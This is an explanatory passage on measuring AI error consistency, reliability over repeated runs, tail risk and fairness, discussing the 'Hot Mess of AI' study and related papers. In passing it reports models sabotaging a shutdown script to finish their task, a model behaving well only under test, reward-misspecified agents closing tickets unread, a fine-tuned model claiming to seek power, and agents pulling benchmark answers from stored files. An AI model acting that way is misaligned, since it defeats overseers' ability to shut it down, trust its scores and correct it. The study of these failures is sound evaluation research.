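The cross term, 2(1 − p)(p − Y), drops out because p − Y averages zero. Since Y is 0 or 1, the mean squared error is the failure rate, 1 − p, and the variance is p(1 − p).

For agent A, p is 0.7 on every task, so the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For agent B, the squared bias is 0 on the tasks it always solves and 1 on the tasks it always fails, which averages 0.30. Its variance is 0 on every task. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) defines error-incoherence as the variance summed over all tasks divided by the error summed over all tasks.

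| | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| Agent B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator has to calculate the two components for each task and then average them. If the evaluator pooled all of agent B's runs as if they came from one task, p would be 0.7 and agent B would look exactly like agent A.

The same arithmetic works for amounts. The agent that always refunds $35 instead of $40 has a squared bias of 25 and no variance, while the agent that pays $30 or $50 at random has no bias and a variance of 100. Pass/fail scores carry less information than amounts because they treat all failures as identical. Suppose agent B always fails a three-option question, picking each wrong option half the time. Its pass/fail variance is zero. If the evaluator instead records 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and sums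 the squared differences from the right answer, the error is 2. Squared bias accounts for 1.5 of this and variance for 0.5, so error-incoherence is 0.25.

### What counts as random

In the textbook decomposition, random error is how much the predictions for a given case vary when the same kind of model is trained many times, on different samples of data or from different random starting points. A third term covers noise in the targets. Hägele and colleagues instead run one trained model on the same task repeatedly and assume that the targets contain no noise.

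This changes which errors count as systematic. Suppose one training run produces a chatbot that misstates the returns policy, though most other runs would not. Under the textbook version, its mistakes are mainly variance, while under the fixed-model version they are bias, because this chatbot repeats them every day. The fixed-model version seems more useful to a shop buying one system, and the textbook version to a developer deciding whether to change the training method.

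An evaluator also has to decide what else may vary between runs. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and sampled three answers with each. Some of the variance they measured therefore comes from changing the prompt. If they had used one fixed prompt, a mistake it caused every time would have counted as bias.

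Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) separate these two sources in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They asked each of 20 factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat, and sampled 20 answers to each version. They then split the variation in answers into variation between framings and variation within each framing. Where answers varied a lot, the variation within framings was several times larger than the variation between them.

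After a single run, every failure looks systematic because there is no other run to compare it with. With K runs, the observed variance is on average (K − 1)/K of the true variance, and the rest is counted as squared bias. Agent A's error-incoherence would be measured as about 0.56 instead of 0.7 with five runs per task, and about 0.68 with 30. For pass/fail data, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by multiplying the observed variance by K/(K − 1). Hägele and colleagues knew of no unbiased estimator for their own measures, so they drew 100 answers per question from one model and checked when the estimates stabilized. The averages over all questions were stable at about 30 answers per question, but the estimates for individual questions were not necessarily stable.

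### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele and colleagues asked whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", acting in ways that serve no goal. They treated bias as a sign of the first and variance as a sign of the second. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, and repeated some comparisons of model size on Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The work dates from summer 2025, so all of these models are now old.

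The tasks were GPQA, 5,700 MMLU questions, the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, and Model-Written Evals, a set of questions about AI risk, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Every question or task had at least 30 samples.

For multiple-choice questions, their main measure replaces squared error with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Let f be the model's probabilities for the options on one run, and let y put probability 1 on the right option. To get the average prediction, f̄, they average the logarithms of the probabilities over runs and rescale the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. The decomposition is then:

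average cross-entropy = D(y‖f̄) + average of D(f̄‖f)

D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The term D(y‖f̄) replaces squared bias, and the other term is the variance. In the main results, Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models stated a probability for each option. The open-weight models only chose a letter, which counts as a probability of 1 for that option and 0 for the others. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, Hägele and colleagues changed the zeros to about 10⁻¹².

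For code, each run produces a list of ones and zeros that records which of the task's unit tests the agent's solution passed, and the target is all ones. They calculate squared bias and variance for each test as for agent A, then average over the tests. If an agent always passes one of a task's two tests and passes the other half the time, the error is 0.25, divided equally between squared bias and variance. This measure is more forgiving than the benchmark's own score, which requires a solution to pass every test.

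Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose with length, measured by how many tokens a model used on average for a question, or how many actions it took on a coding task. This held on GPQA, SWE-bench, and the AI-risk questions that they report. However, they left out the sets of AI-risk questions that showed no noticeable trend, so the pattern may be less general than the abstract suggests.

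Harder questions take longer reasoning, so length could be a sign of difficulty. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, while accuracy was about the same. This doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model inconsistent, because a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options, while a long one could end at almost any of them. The difference would then come from the questions. When the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length itself isn't the cause.

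The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed flat or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest questions. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an algorithm that minimises a function step by step. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance.

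They also include an older survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. This result seems to deserve little weight because the survey recorded impressions, not errors.

As theory predicts, averaging several answers, known as ensembling, reduced variance in proportion to the size of the ensemble and left bias unchanged. The experiment used 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini to form ensembles of up to 32 answers. This is probably the most practical use of the decomposition. If agent A's runs are independent, taking the majority decision from seven runs would raise its success rate from 70% to about 87%. Agent B would stay at 70% however many times the shop ran it, and would need better tools, instructions or training.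 Voting only works if the shop can collect the decisions before acting on any of them, because refunds are hard to take back.

### A share that rises with accuracy

The results on model size are hard to interpret because error-incoherence can rise even when both systematic and random error shrink. For a single pass/fail task, it equals p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which is just p, the success rate. If agent A improves from 70% to 90% on every task, its squared bias falls from 0.09 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.21 to 0.09, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

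The KL version is more extreme when models choose a single letter. As Graham and colleagues point out, if the most common answer is right, the average prediction puts nearly all its probability on that answer. The bias almost vanishes, and any remaining error counts as variance. Agent A would therefore score about 1 instead of 0.7. They ran some invented answers to a three-option question through the code that Hägele and colleagues had released:

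| Nine answers to one question | Error-incoherence (KL) |
|---|---|
| 8 right, 1 wrong | 1.000 |
| 1 right, 8 giving the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| 3 for each option | 0.940 |

A model that is nearly always right therefore scores as more incoherent than one that seems to be guessing. Across a benchmark, questions that a model always gets wrong in the same way add to the total error but not to the variance. If a larger model answers those questions correctly, they no longer add to its total error, so its error-incoherence rises even if its other answers are no less stable. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the reported trend with model size.

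They then reanalysed the original data with four other measures: the entropy of the answers (how widely they spread over the options), how often two answers to the same question disagreed, how often an answer differed from the model's most common one, and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA.

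These results don't refute the original ones, because the two address different questions. Larger models can give steadier answers overall while a growing share of their remaining mistakes is random. Larger models do not behave more erratically in these data, so interpreting the original finding that way would be wrong here.

The finding on length holds up better. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, so the link between accuracy and error-incoherence should, if anything, have lowered error-incoherence on questions with long reasoning. But wrong answer keys could also explain the finding. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the correct answer appears to have pure bias. If wrong keys are spread evenly over a benchmark, they would make up more of the total error on easy questions, where there are few real mistakes, than on hard ones. Error-incoherence would then rise with difficulty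 for reasons unrelated to the models. Hägele and colleagues assume that the labels are correct, so their results can't rule this out.

### How random failures are in practice

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, using two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Agent A would do so on only 17% of tasks and agent B on all of them, so the real models were much closer to agent B on this measure.

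Zhou and colleagues don't report error-incoherence, but their figures put an upper limit on it. They report the intraclass correlation, which here means the share of the variation in single outcomes that comes from differences between problems rather than between runs. For pass/fail data, error-incoherence equals (1 − intraclass correlation) × success rate. The correlation is 0 for agent A and 1 for agent B, which gives error-incoherence of 0.7 and 0, as before. The median correlation among the 14 models they pooled was 0.744, so a model at the median would have an error-incoherence of at most 0.26.

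Other tasks show a similar pattern. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that only 22.5% of model-task pairs had mixed outcomes across runs on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that when problems were made by filling templates with different values, failures clustered on a few of those values and recurred when a model tried the same problem again.

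The balance between systematic and random error depends on the settings. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 where the provider allowed it, and note that related work commonly uses 0.6 to 1.0, which would produce more variation between runs. Their problems also required a single answer rather than a long series of actions, so an agent running for several hours may not fail as consistently.

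*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to find the opposite because it compares pairs of models on the same questions. In these comparisons, noise from rerunning a model usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the difference in difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the standard error from rerunning. An evaluator comparing two versions of an agent may therefore gain a lot from repeated runs, even if most of each version's failures are systematic.

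### From inconsistent errors to misalignment

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. This inference requires bias to indicate a wrong goal, which the measure can't establish. Agent B might fail on 30% of claims because its training rewarded it for saving the shop money, or because it can't read scanned receipts. The squared bias is 0.30 in both cases. RobertM makes this objection to the experiment with small models in a blog post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Those models' bias came from a lack of ability, so its decline with size is weak evidence of what a more capable system would aim for.

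Bias is also defined only relative to a target, and the target may be wrong. If a shop trains and scores its agent on how quickly it closes tickets, an agent that closes them unread has no measured error to split into bias and variance. Hägele and colleagues accept this point. They believe their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind, but they worry that bias from a badly specified training objective will come to dominate as models improve. Similarly, if a model behaves well only during tests, its misconduct elsewhere would count as bias, but the evaluator would not see it.

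Hägele and colleagues could not measure bias or calculate error-incoherence when they removed the answer options from the AI-risk questions, because the open-ended answers had no target. Instead, they converted each answer into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured the variance of the vectors. This variance generally rose with the length of the reasoning, but it mixes differences in wording with differences in position. Graham and colleagues encountered this problem when they checked their own method with a smaller embedding model. Clustering by embeddings divided a set of 20 answers into 6.3 groups on average, while a language model told to separate only incompatible positions found 1.5.

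Even real differences in position don't always mean a model lacks a stable goal. Graham and colleagues give two other causes, ambiguity and indifference. In one study they cite, models told to allow a shutdown often sabotaged the shutdown script so they could finish their task. The resistance largely disappeared in later work, when researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority. In another study, a model that had to choose which country's citizens to save varied its choices, but GPT-4o always took a neutral option when researchers offered one.

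A model can also have a high variance share and a very low error rate. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone that it won't pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that this would be a much better position to be in, and that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. The reply is partly right, since a goal that changes from run to run is harder to pursue across many runs. But one run may be enough to delete a database, and the ratio doesn't show how often that happens. Evaluators should report squared bias and variance alongside the ratio.

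The criticism changed how the researchers describe their work. In another reply, a member of the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract used "incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the result on length as their most robust finding.

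Graham and colleagues have since tested newer models, but with a different measure. They wrote 175 questions that were either high-stakes or had a clear answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers, and drew 20 answers to each. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Answers from the 16 standard models, which ranged from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. This suggests that current models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions. The study doesn't test the finding on length, because most of the models had no reasoning mode or had it switched off, and the rest used little reasoning.

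Models that researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave were much less consistent. GPT-4.1 gave the same account of itself all 20 times, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts. When asked about unintended goals, that version said in one answer that it sought maximum power and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place. Its training had made it both harmful and inconsistent, so an evaluator who assumed that a high-variance model would cause nothing worse than accidents would have misjudged it. Some of the inconsistency may be damage from the fine-tuning, since this model also scored 16 percentage points lower than GPT-4.1 on a test of school mathematics.

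## The spread and severity of outcomes over repeated runs

Splitting errors into bias and variance helps a developer decide what to fix. A shop about to deploy a refund agent also needs to know whether a second attempt would succeed after the first fails, whether the agent treats identical claims alike, and how much damage its worst runs could do. Evaluators can answer these questions from the same repeated runs, but they need to summarize the results differently.

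### At least one success, or success every time

Let p be an agent's chance of success on one task, and assume that its runs are independent. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. pass^k (read as "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed, which is p^k. Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The evaluator calculates each measure for every task and averages it over tasks.

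Agent A from the previous section has a 70% chance of success on every claim, while agent B always solves the same 70% of claims.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass@5 | 0.998 | 0.70 |
| pass^5 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.16 | 1 |

As with bias and variance, pooling all the claims first would make agent B look like agent A.

pass@k suits tasks where something can pick out the good attempt, such as code that comes with tests. The paper that introduced pass^k, *τ-bench* (2024), proposes it for work such as customer service, where reliability matters more than finding one solution. Each run in that benchmark starts from the same request and the same database, and only the course of the conversation varies. However, a shop that handles each claim once can still expect 70% of claims to go right with either agent. pass^k is more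 useful for deciding which kinds of claim the agent can handle without supervision.

Neither outcome consistency nor the gap between pass@k and pass^k distinguishes reliable success from reliable failure. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical tasks with several stages, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.54 on pass@3 and 0.31 on pass^3 for one group of 48 tasks. For another group of 18 tasks, it never succeeded, so both scores were zero and there was no gap. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by separately counting the tasks that an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none.

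Agents with similar success rates in single runs can differ widely in how consistently they succeed over repeated runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business workflows in areas such as retail and car insurance. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%, a gap of nine points. The gap grew to 30 points on pass^20, the chance of succeeding in all of 20 runs, where they scored 47.5% and 17.6%. If Opus 5 had had the same 66.5% chance of success on every workflow, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so it must have been highly dependable on roughly half of them.

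The two measures can also show what training changed. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning on the same 507 workflows. Its average success rate rose by between 4 and 15 percentage points in each of five business areas, and pass^5 and pass^20 rose too. The changes in pass@5 and pass@20 were too small to distinguish from zero. Training seems to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without letting it solve many new ones. Despite the higher averages, the observed success rate fell on 126 workflows and rose on 291, although many of these changes were small enough to be noise.

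### What a handful of runs can show

Evaluators estimate p from a limited number of runs, and putting the observed success rate directly into the formulas gives biased results. With five runs per claim, agent A's observed rate will often be 0.6, 0.8 or 1 instead of 0.7. Squaring makes this scatter inflate the consistency score. If the true consistency is C, the expected score from K runs is C + (1 − C)/K. For agent A that is 0.16 + 0.84/5, or about 0.33, which is about twice the true figure. An evaluator can remove the bias by multiplying the observed score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1.

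Rabanser and colleagues changed their formula for outcome consistency after readers found a mistake. The original divided one estimate of each task's variance by another, and the two estimates differed by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, unless every run agreed. Any task with mixed results therefore scored zero, whether the agent succeeded in one of five runs or three of five. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for their study, explains that the new formula describes the observed runs and does not estimate a wider population of runs. This choice is reasonable, but it makes scores from five runs hard to compare with scores from 20. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score 0.2 on average with five runs and 0.05 with 20.

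pass^k has a similar problem. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the unbiased estimate given in *τ-bench* is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 4/10, or 0.4. Cubing the observed rate of 0.8 gives 0.51. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses this second method with five runs per task. For agent A, the same method would put pass^5 at 0.31 on average, when the true value is 0.17.

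Running the same tasks more times doesn't replace adding more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty with 20 runs each. The standard error of the average success rate was 0.073 when they allowed for differences between tasks, but 0.025 when they treated all 400 runs as separate tasks. The second method makes the error bar about a third of its proper width.

Runs may also fail together because they share a faulty server or a cached result. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that such shared conditions can only raise pass^k above the average success rate to the power k. A large gap between the two values is therefore a reason to inspect the runs before treating them as independent, although differences in task difficulty also produce this gap.

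### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., ICML 2026) is the broadest test of these ideas so far. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that remained after an audit removed flawed ones.

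Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with simulated faults in the agent's tools, and with changed data formats. For each test, the robustness score is accuracy under the new conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1, so an agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for robustness, consistency, and how well agents' confidence predicted success.

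Reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over the 24 months the models span. It rose moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but carry them out in a different order, which matters if a process stops halfway. For example, an agent that stops after charging a customer's card but before checking the stock may have charged for an item that is unavailable.

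Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 in the dashboard's overall table. Correcting for the bias of using only five runs would lower that range to about 0.44 to 0.84. These scores also depend partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures independent of it. An agent that is right half the time can have any consistency from 0 to 1, while one that is right 17% of the time can't score below 0.44. The least accurate agent in the table, at 16.7%, scored 0.80, and an agent with 50.3% accuracy had the lowest score, 0.55. The intraclass correlation from the previous section avoids this problem because it is zero for any agent whose chance of success is the same on every task, whatever that chance is.

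Most agents coped well with simulated tool faults, with a median score of 1.00, but the test may have been too easy. The researchers introduced a fault in 20% of calls. In their published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery respectively, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

Agents did worse when the instructions were reworded, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96 and a median of 0.87. GPT-4o wrote the new versions in the style of hurried users, with abbreviations, missing punctuation and typos. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does less harm on tau-bench than in an open-ended web search because tau-bench leaves an agent few valid ways to act.

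Some of the drop could come from the rewordings, which are supposed to keep the meaning intact. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. If rewording can accidentally make a question easier, it can presumably also make one harder by losing a detail. A reviewer could check for this by comparing a sample of the original questions with their rewordings.

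Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used two benchmarks and one software framework for each, and another framework might give an agent a different profile. They set the temperature to zero where possible, which may overstate reliability in ordinary use. Reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran at their defaults, so their consistency is not entirely comparable with that of other models. The researchers also found that agents could sometimes get GAIA's answers from a stored file or copies on the web, and blocked those routes for the final version.

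### Would a good enough agent make these measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that developers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, measuring accuracy alone can't separate agents like A and B, even though only B fails on a fixed set of tasks that its owner could route to staff.

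A lower bound on pass^k shows how far each side is right. If an agent's average success rate is m, its pass^k is at least 1 − k(1 − m). At 70% accuracy, the bound for five runs is below zero and guarantees nothing, which is why agents A and B can differ so much. At 99%, it guarantees a pass^5 of at least 95%. Consistency therefore becomes gradually redundant as accuracy rises, well before accuracy reaches 100%. But this only holds under the test's conditions, since an agent could score 99% on the original instructions and do badly when a customer words them differently. High accuracy also doesn't limit how much harm the remaining 1% of runs can do.

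### Frequency times severity

Rabanser and colleagues measure severity separately from success. On tau-bench they asked GPT-4o to read each trajectory and look for violations such as changing a booking without permission, charging the wrong amount or failing to check the customer's identity. GPT-4o rated each problem from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted the ratings into weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Only the worst violation in a task counts. The risk is then:

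risk = probability of a violation × average severity when there is one

Two of the most accurate agents on the dashboard had similar accuracy but differed widely in risk. One had an accuracy of 80%, broke a rule in about 1% of tasks and had an average severity of 0.12, giving a risk of roughly 0.001. The other had an accuracy of 79% but broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, giving a risk of roughly 0.03.

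The newest models generally broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, which is hard to reconcile with the dashboard, where nine of the 15 agents have an average severity above 0.5. The labels are also lenient, because the final score counts a rating of 6 to 8 as medium, although GPT-4o's instructions define that range as high, with the exposure of personal information as an example.

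The Princeton researchers report safety separately because averaging it into the overall reliability score could hide rare but serious failures. If safety were a fourth equal part of that score, a risk of 0.03 would lower it by less than 0.01. They also consider breaking constraints a different kind of behaviour from performing a task unreliably.

But the risk formula is also an average, so it can hide the same failures. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks has the same risk, 0.025, as one that commits a critical violation in 2.5%. The weights treat one critical violation, such as deleting a database, as equal to four minor ones, which few organizations would accept.

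### Measuring the tail

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, call for benchmarks that report severity and the tails of the distribution as well as the mean. Quantiles and expected shortfall are two standard tools for this. The 95% quantile of losses is the loss that 95% of runs do not exceed. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst runs, such as the worst 5%.

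Suppose agent C loses $10 in 10% of runs, and agent D loses $1,000 in one run out of 1,000. Neither loses anything otherwise.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $1 | $1 |
| 95% quantile | $10 | $0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | $10 | $20 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | $10 | $100 |

The average doesn't distinguish the agents, and the quantile makes agent D look harmless because all its losses lie beyond the cut-off. Expected shortfall includes those losses, and the difference between the agents grows as the evaluator averages over a smaller share of the worst runs.

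Both tools need losses on a common scale, which is easy for refunds but difficult for a leaked medical record. Another option is to set a separate limit on catastrophic failures. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes CCPO, a method that looks for the cheapest way to run an agent within separate limits on reliability and catastrophic failure. It can reject a configuration with good average results if its rare failures are too severe.

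### When a test finds no failures

Expected shortfall depends on events that may never occur in a test. Agent D has a 74% chance of losing nothing in 300 runs, in which case its measured shortfall would be zero.

An evaluator who sees no failures can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. If the true rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of about 3/n, often called the rule of three. For 300 runs the limit is about 1%, and an agent with that failure rate would still complete all 300 without a failure about 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate this way.

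The rule assumes the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. Five runs on each of the 26 tau-bench tasks make 130 runs. If none contained a serious violation, the upper limit would be 2.3% for independent runs. If an agent behaves the same way on every run of a task, only the 26 tasks count and the limit rises to about 11%. The limit also applies only to the kinds of task in the test, and only if the judge would have noticed a violation.

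Reports from real use often give the number of failures but not the number of runs. Pan and colleagues point out that such counts are not rates unless someone also records exposure, such as hours of work or the number of tool calls. Three wrongly deleted files would be alarming in 100 runs and much less so in 10 million.

### When the right answer is a distribution

Consistency is not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time, and advise evaluators to leave out measures that conflict with a tool's purpose. For some tasks, evaluators can also specify how much the outputs should vary.

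Suppose a shop asks its agent to pick one of ten tills at random each day for a cash check. Any till is a valid choice on a given day, but an agent that chose till 7 on most days would be failing at the task, because staff at the other tills would soon learn that they were unlikely to be checked. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, report that GPT-4o can answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Each of those answers is valid, and a model that always answered 7 would have perfect consistency.

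An evaluator can measure this kind of error with the total variation distance between the outputs and the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap, and it equals the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. If the target gives each of ten numbers a 10% chance and a model answers 7 in 60% of runs, the distance is at least 0.5. It is exactly 0.5 if no other number comes up in more than 10% of runs, and 0.8 if all the other answers are 3.

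Small samples make even a perfect random generator look biased. Its average measured distance from uniform would be about 0.35 with ten runs and still about 0.12 with 100. An evaluator should therefore compare the model's score with the scores a true random generator gets from the same number of runs. Hu and colleagues suggest the KL divergence from the previous section as a possible measure. Total variation is easier to interpret and stays finite when a model never gives one of the possible answers.

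Hu and colleagues describe models that can correctly state that a biased coin lands on heads 70% of the time but don't produce heads at that rate when asked to simulate it. Models also tend to avoid repeats when generating random sequences, as people do. These errors matter for any system that relies on a model's choices being random, including methods that estimate uncertainty by sampling many answers. Developers can often avoid them by having the agent call a random-number generator.

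Hu and colleagues argue that many failures that researchers usually study separately are forms of miscalibration. They suggest comparing the distribution a model produces with the one it should match. They count four types of miscalibration. One is the random-number problem. Another is a loss of diversity, where a model keeps giving a few typical answers although many others are equally valid. They cite research in which leading models produced fewer distinct ideas than human writers, and each stage of training after the first made the outputs less varied. The other two concern whether a model's confidence matches its correctness and whether it can judge its own competence.

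The argument is most convincing when the prompt specifies the distribution, as with a coin or a random number. Loss of diversity is also worth measuring, because a test that scores one answer at a time can't detect it. But the result can depend on which reference distribution someone chooses. Hu and colleagues mention a model that picked the name Avery 40 times more often than its share of the US population would predict. This is clearly an error if the user wanted a representative sample of Americans, but less clearly so if the user wanted a name for a character in a story.

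The framework may also be too broad to explain much. Inventing a legal case and repeating the same plot both depart from some target, but they probably need different remedies. Hu and colleagues call their framework diagnostic and don't claim that miscalibration is the sole root cause of these failures.

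## Measuring slant and group differences in generated text

Two definitions of fairness are common in classification. Write D = 1 for a favorable decision and Y for the decision the system should have made. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favorable decisions in each group:

P(D = 1 | group A) = P(D = 1 | group B)

Equalized odds requires this to hold separately among the cases that deserved a favorable decision and among those that didn't:

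P(D = 1 | Y = y, group A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, group B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The refund classifier from the first section fails both demographic parity and equalized odds, since its selection rate and both of its error rates differed between the groups. A perfect classifier would satisfy equalized odds but still fail demographic parity, because a larger share of group A's claims were valid.

### What a chatbot leaves out

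A chatbot that only explains the returns policy makes no decision, so D is missing. The shop could define D as whether a reply mentions the rule on faulty goods. It would then need Y, a judgment for every conversation of whether the reply should have mentioned the rule. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) makes the same point about language models in general, that group fairness measures need class labels and a count of each group's members under each label.

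An evaluator also has to choose a population over which to measure the rates. The shop knows that its users are customers, but people ask a general-purpose chatbot about homework, illnesses and legal disputes. Suppose the chatbot answers 90% of coding questions well and 60% of medical questions, whoever asks. If 80% of group A's questions and 20% of group B's are about code, and the rest are medical, the overall rates are 84% and 66%. The gap comes entirely from what the groups ask, and it would change if their mix of questions changed.

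### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum et al., 2024) argues that no general-purpose language model can satisfy even one demanding definition of fairness across all its uses. It cites a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair on every distribution of data. Developers can adjust a reoffending-prediction tool for one jurisdiction, but nobody can restrict a general-purpose model to one population.

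The information a model should ignore also depends on the task. A lender shouldn't consider an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to consider a patient's. Developers can't solve this by deleting personal details from the training text, because the details are part of its meaning. In one example, Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. If the mention of Portugal is deleted, the reader can no longer guess that she went to Brazil and spoke the language.

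Fairness can also disappear when developers combine systems. Suppose two filters each pass half of group A and half of group B, and an applicant has to pass both. If the filters pass the same people in group A but their results are independent in group B, half of group A gets through and only a quarter of group B.

These arguments seem right about a model as a whole, and they give good reason to distrust any certificate that calls a model fair without naming a use. But they don't show that measurement is hopeless. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating fairness in specific contexts, and acknowledge that their argument isn't mathematical and that new definitions might avoid the problems.

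Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, offer a way to do this. For a given use, the evaluator specifies the benefit or harm at stake (b), the characteristics that should make no difference (s), and those that can justify different treatment (d). The system is fair if the distribution of b is the same for any two values of s whenever d is the same:

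F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

For the returns chatbot, b could be whether the reply tells customers about every remedy the shop owes them, s could be their dialect, and d could be the fault and the age of the product. Both older definitions are special cases. The condition is equalized odds if b is the decision and d is the right decision, and demographic parity if nothing can justify different treatment. Because the condition compares whole distributions, it would also flag the agent from the first section that paid group A exactly $40 and group B either $30 or $50.

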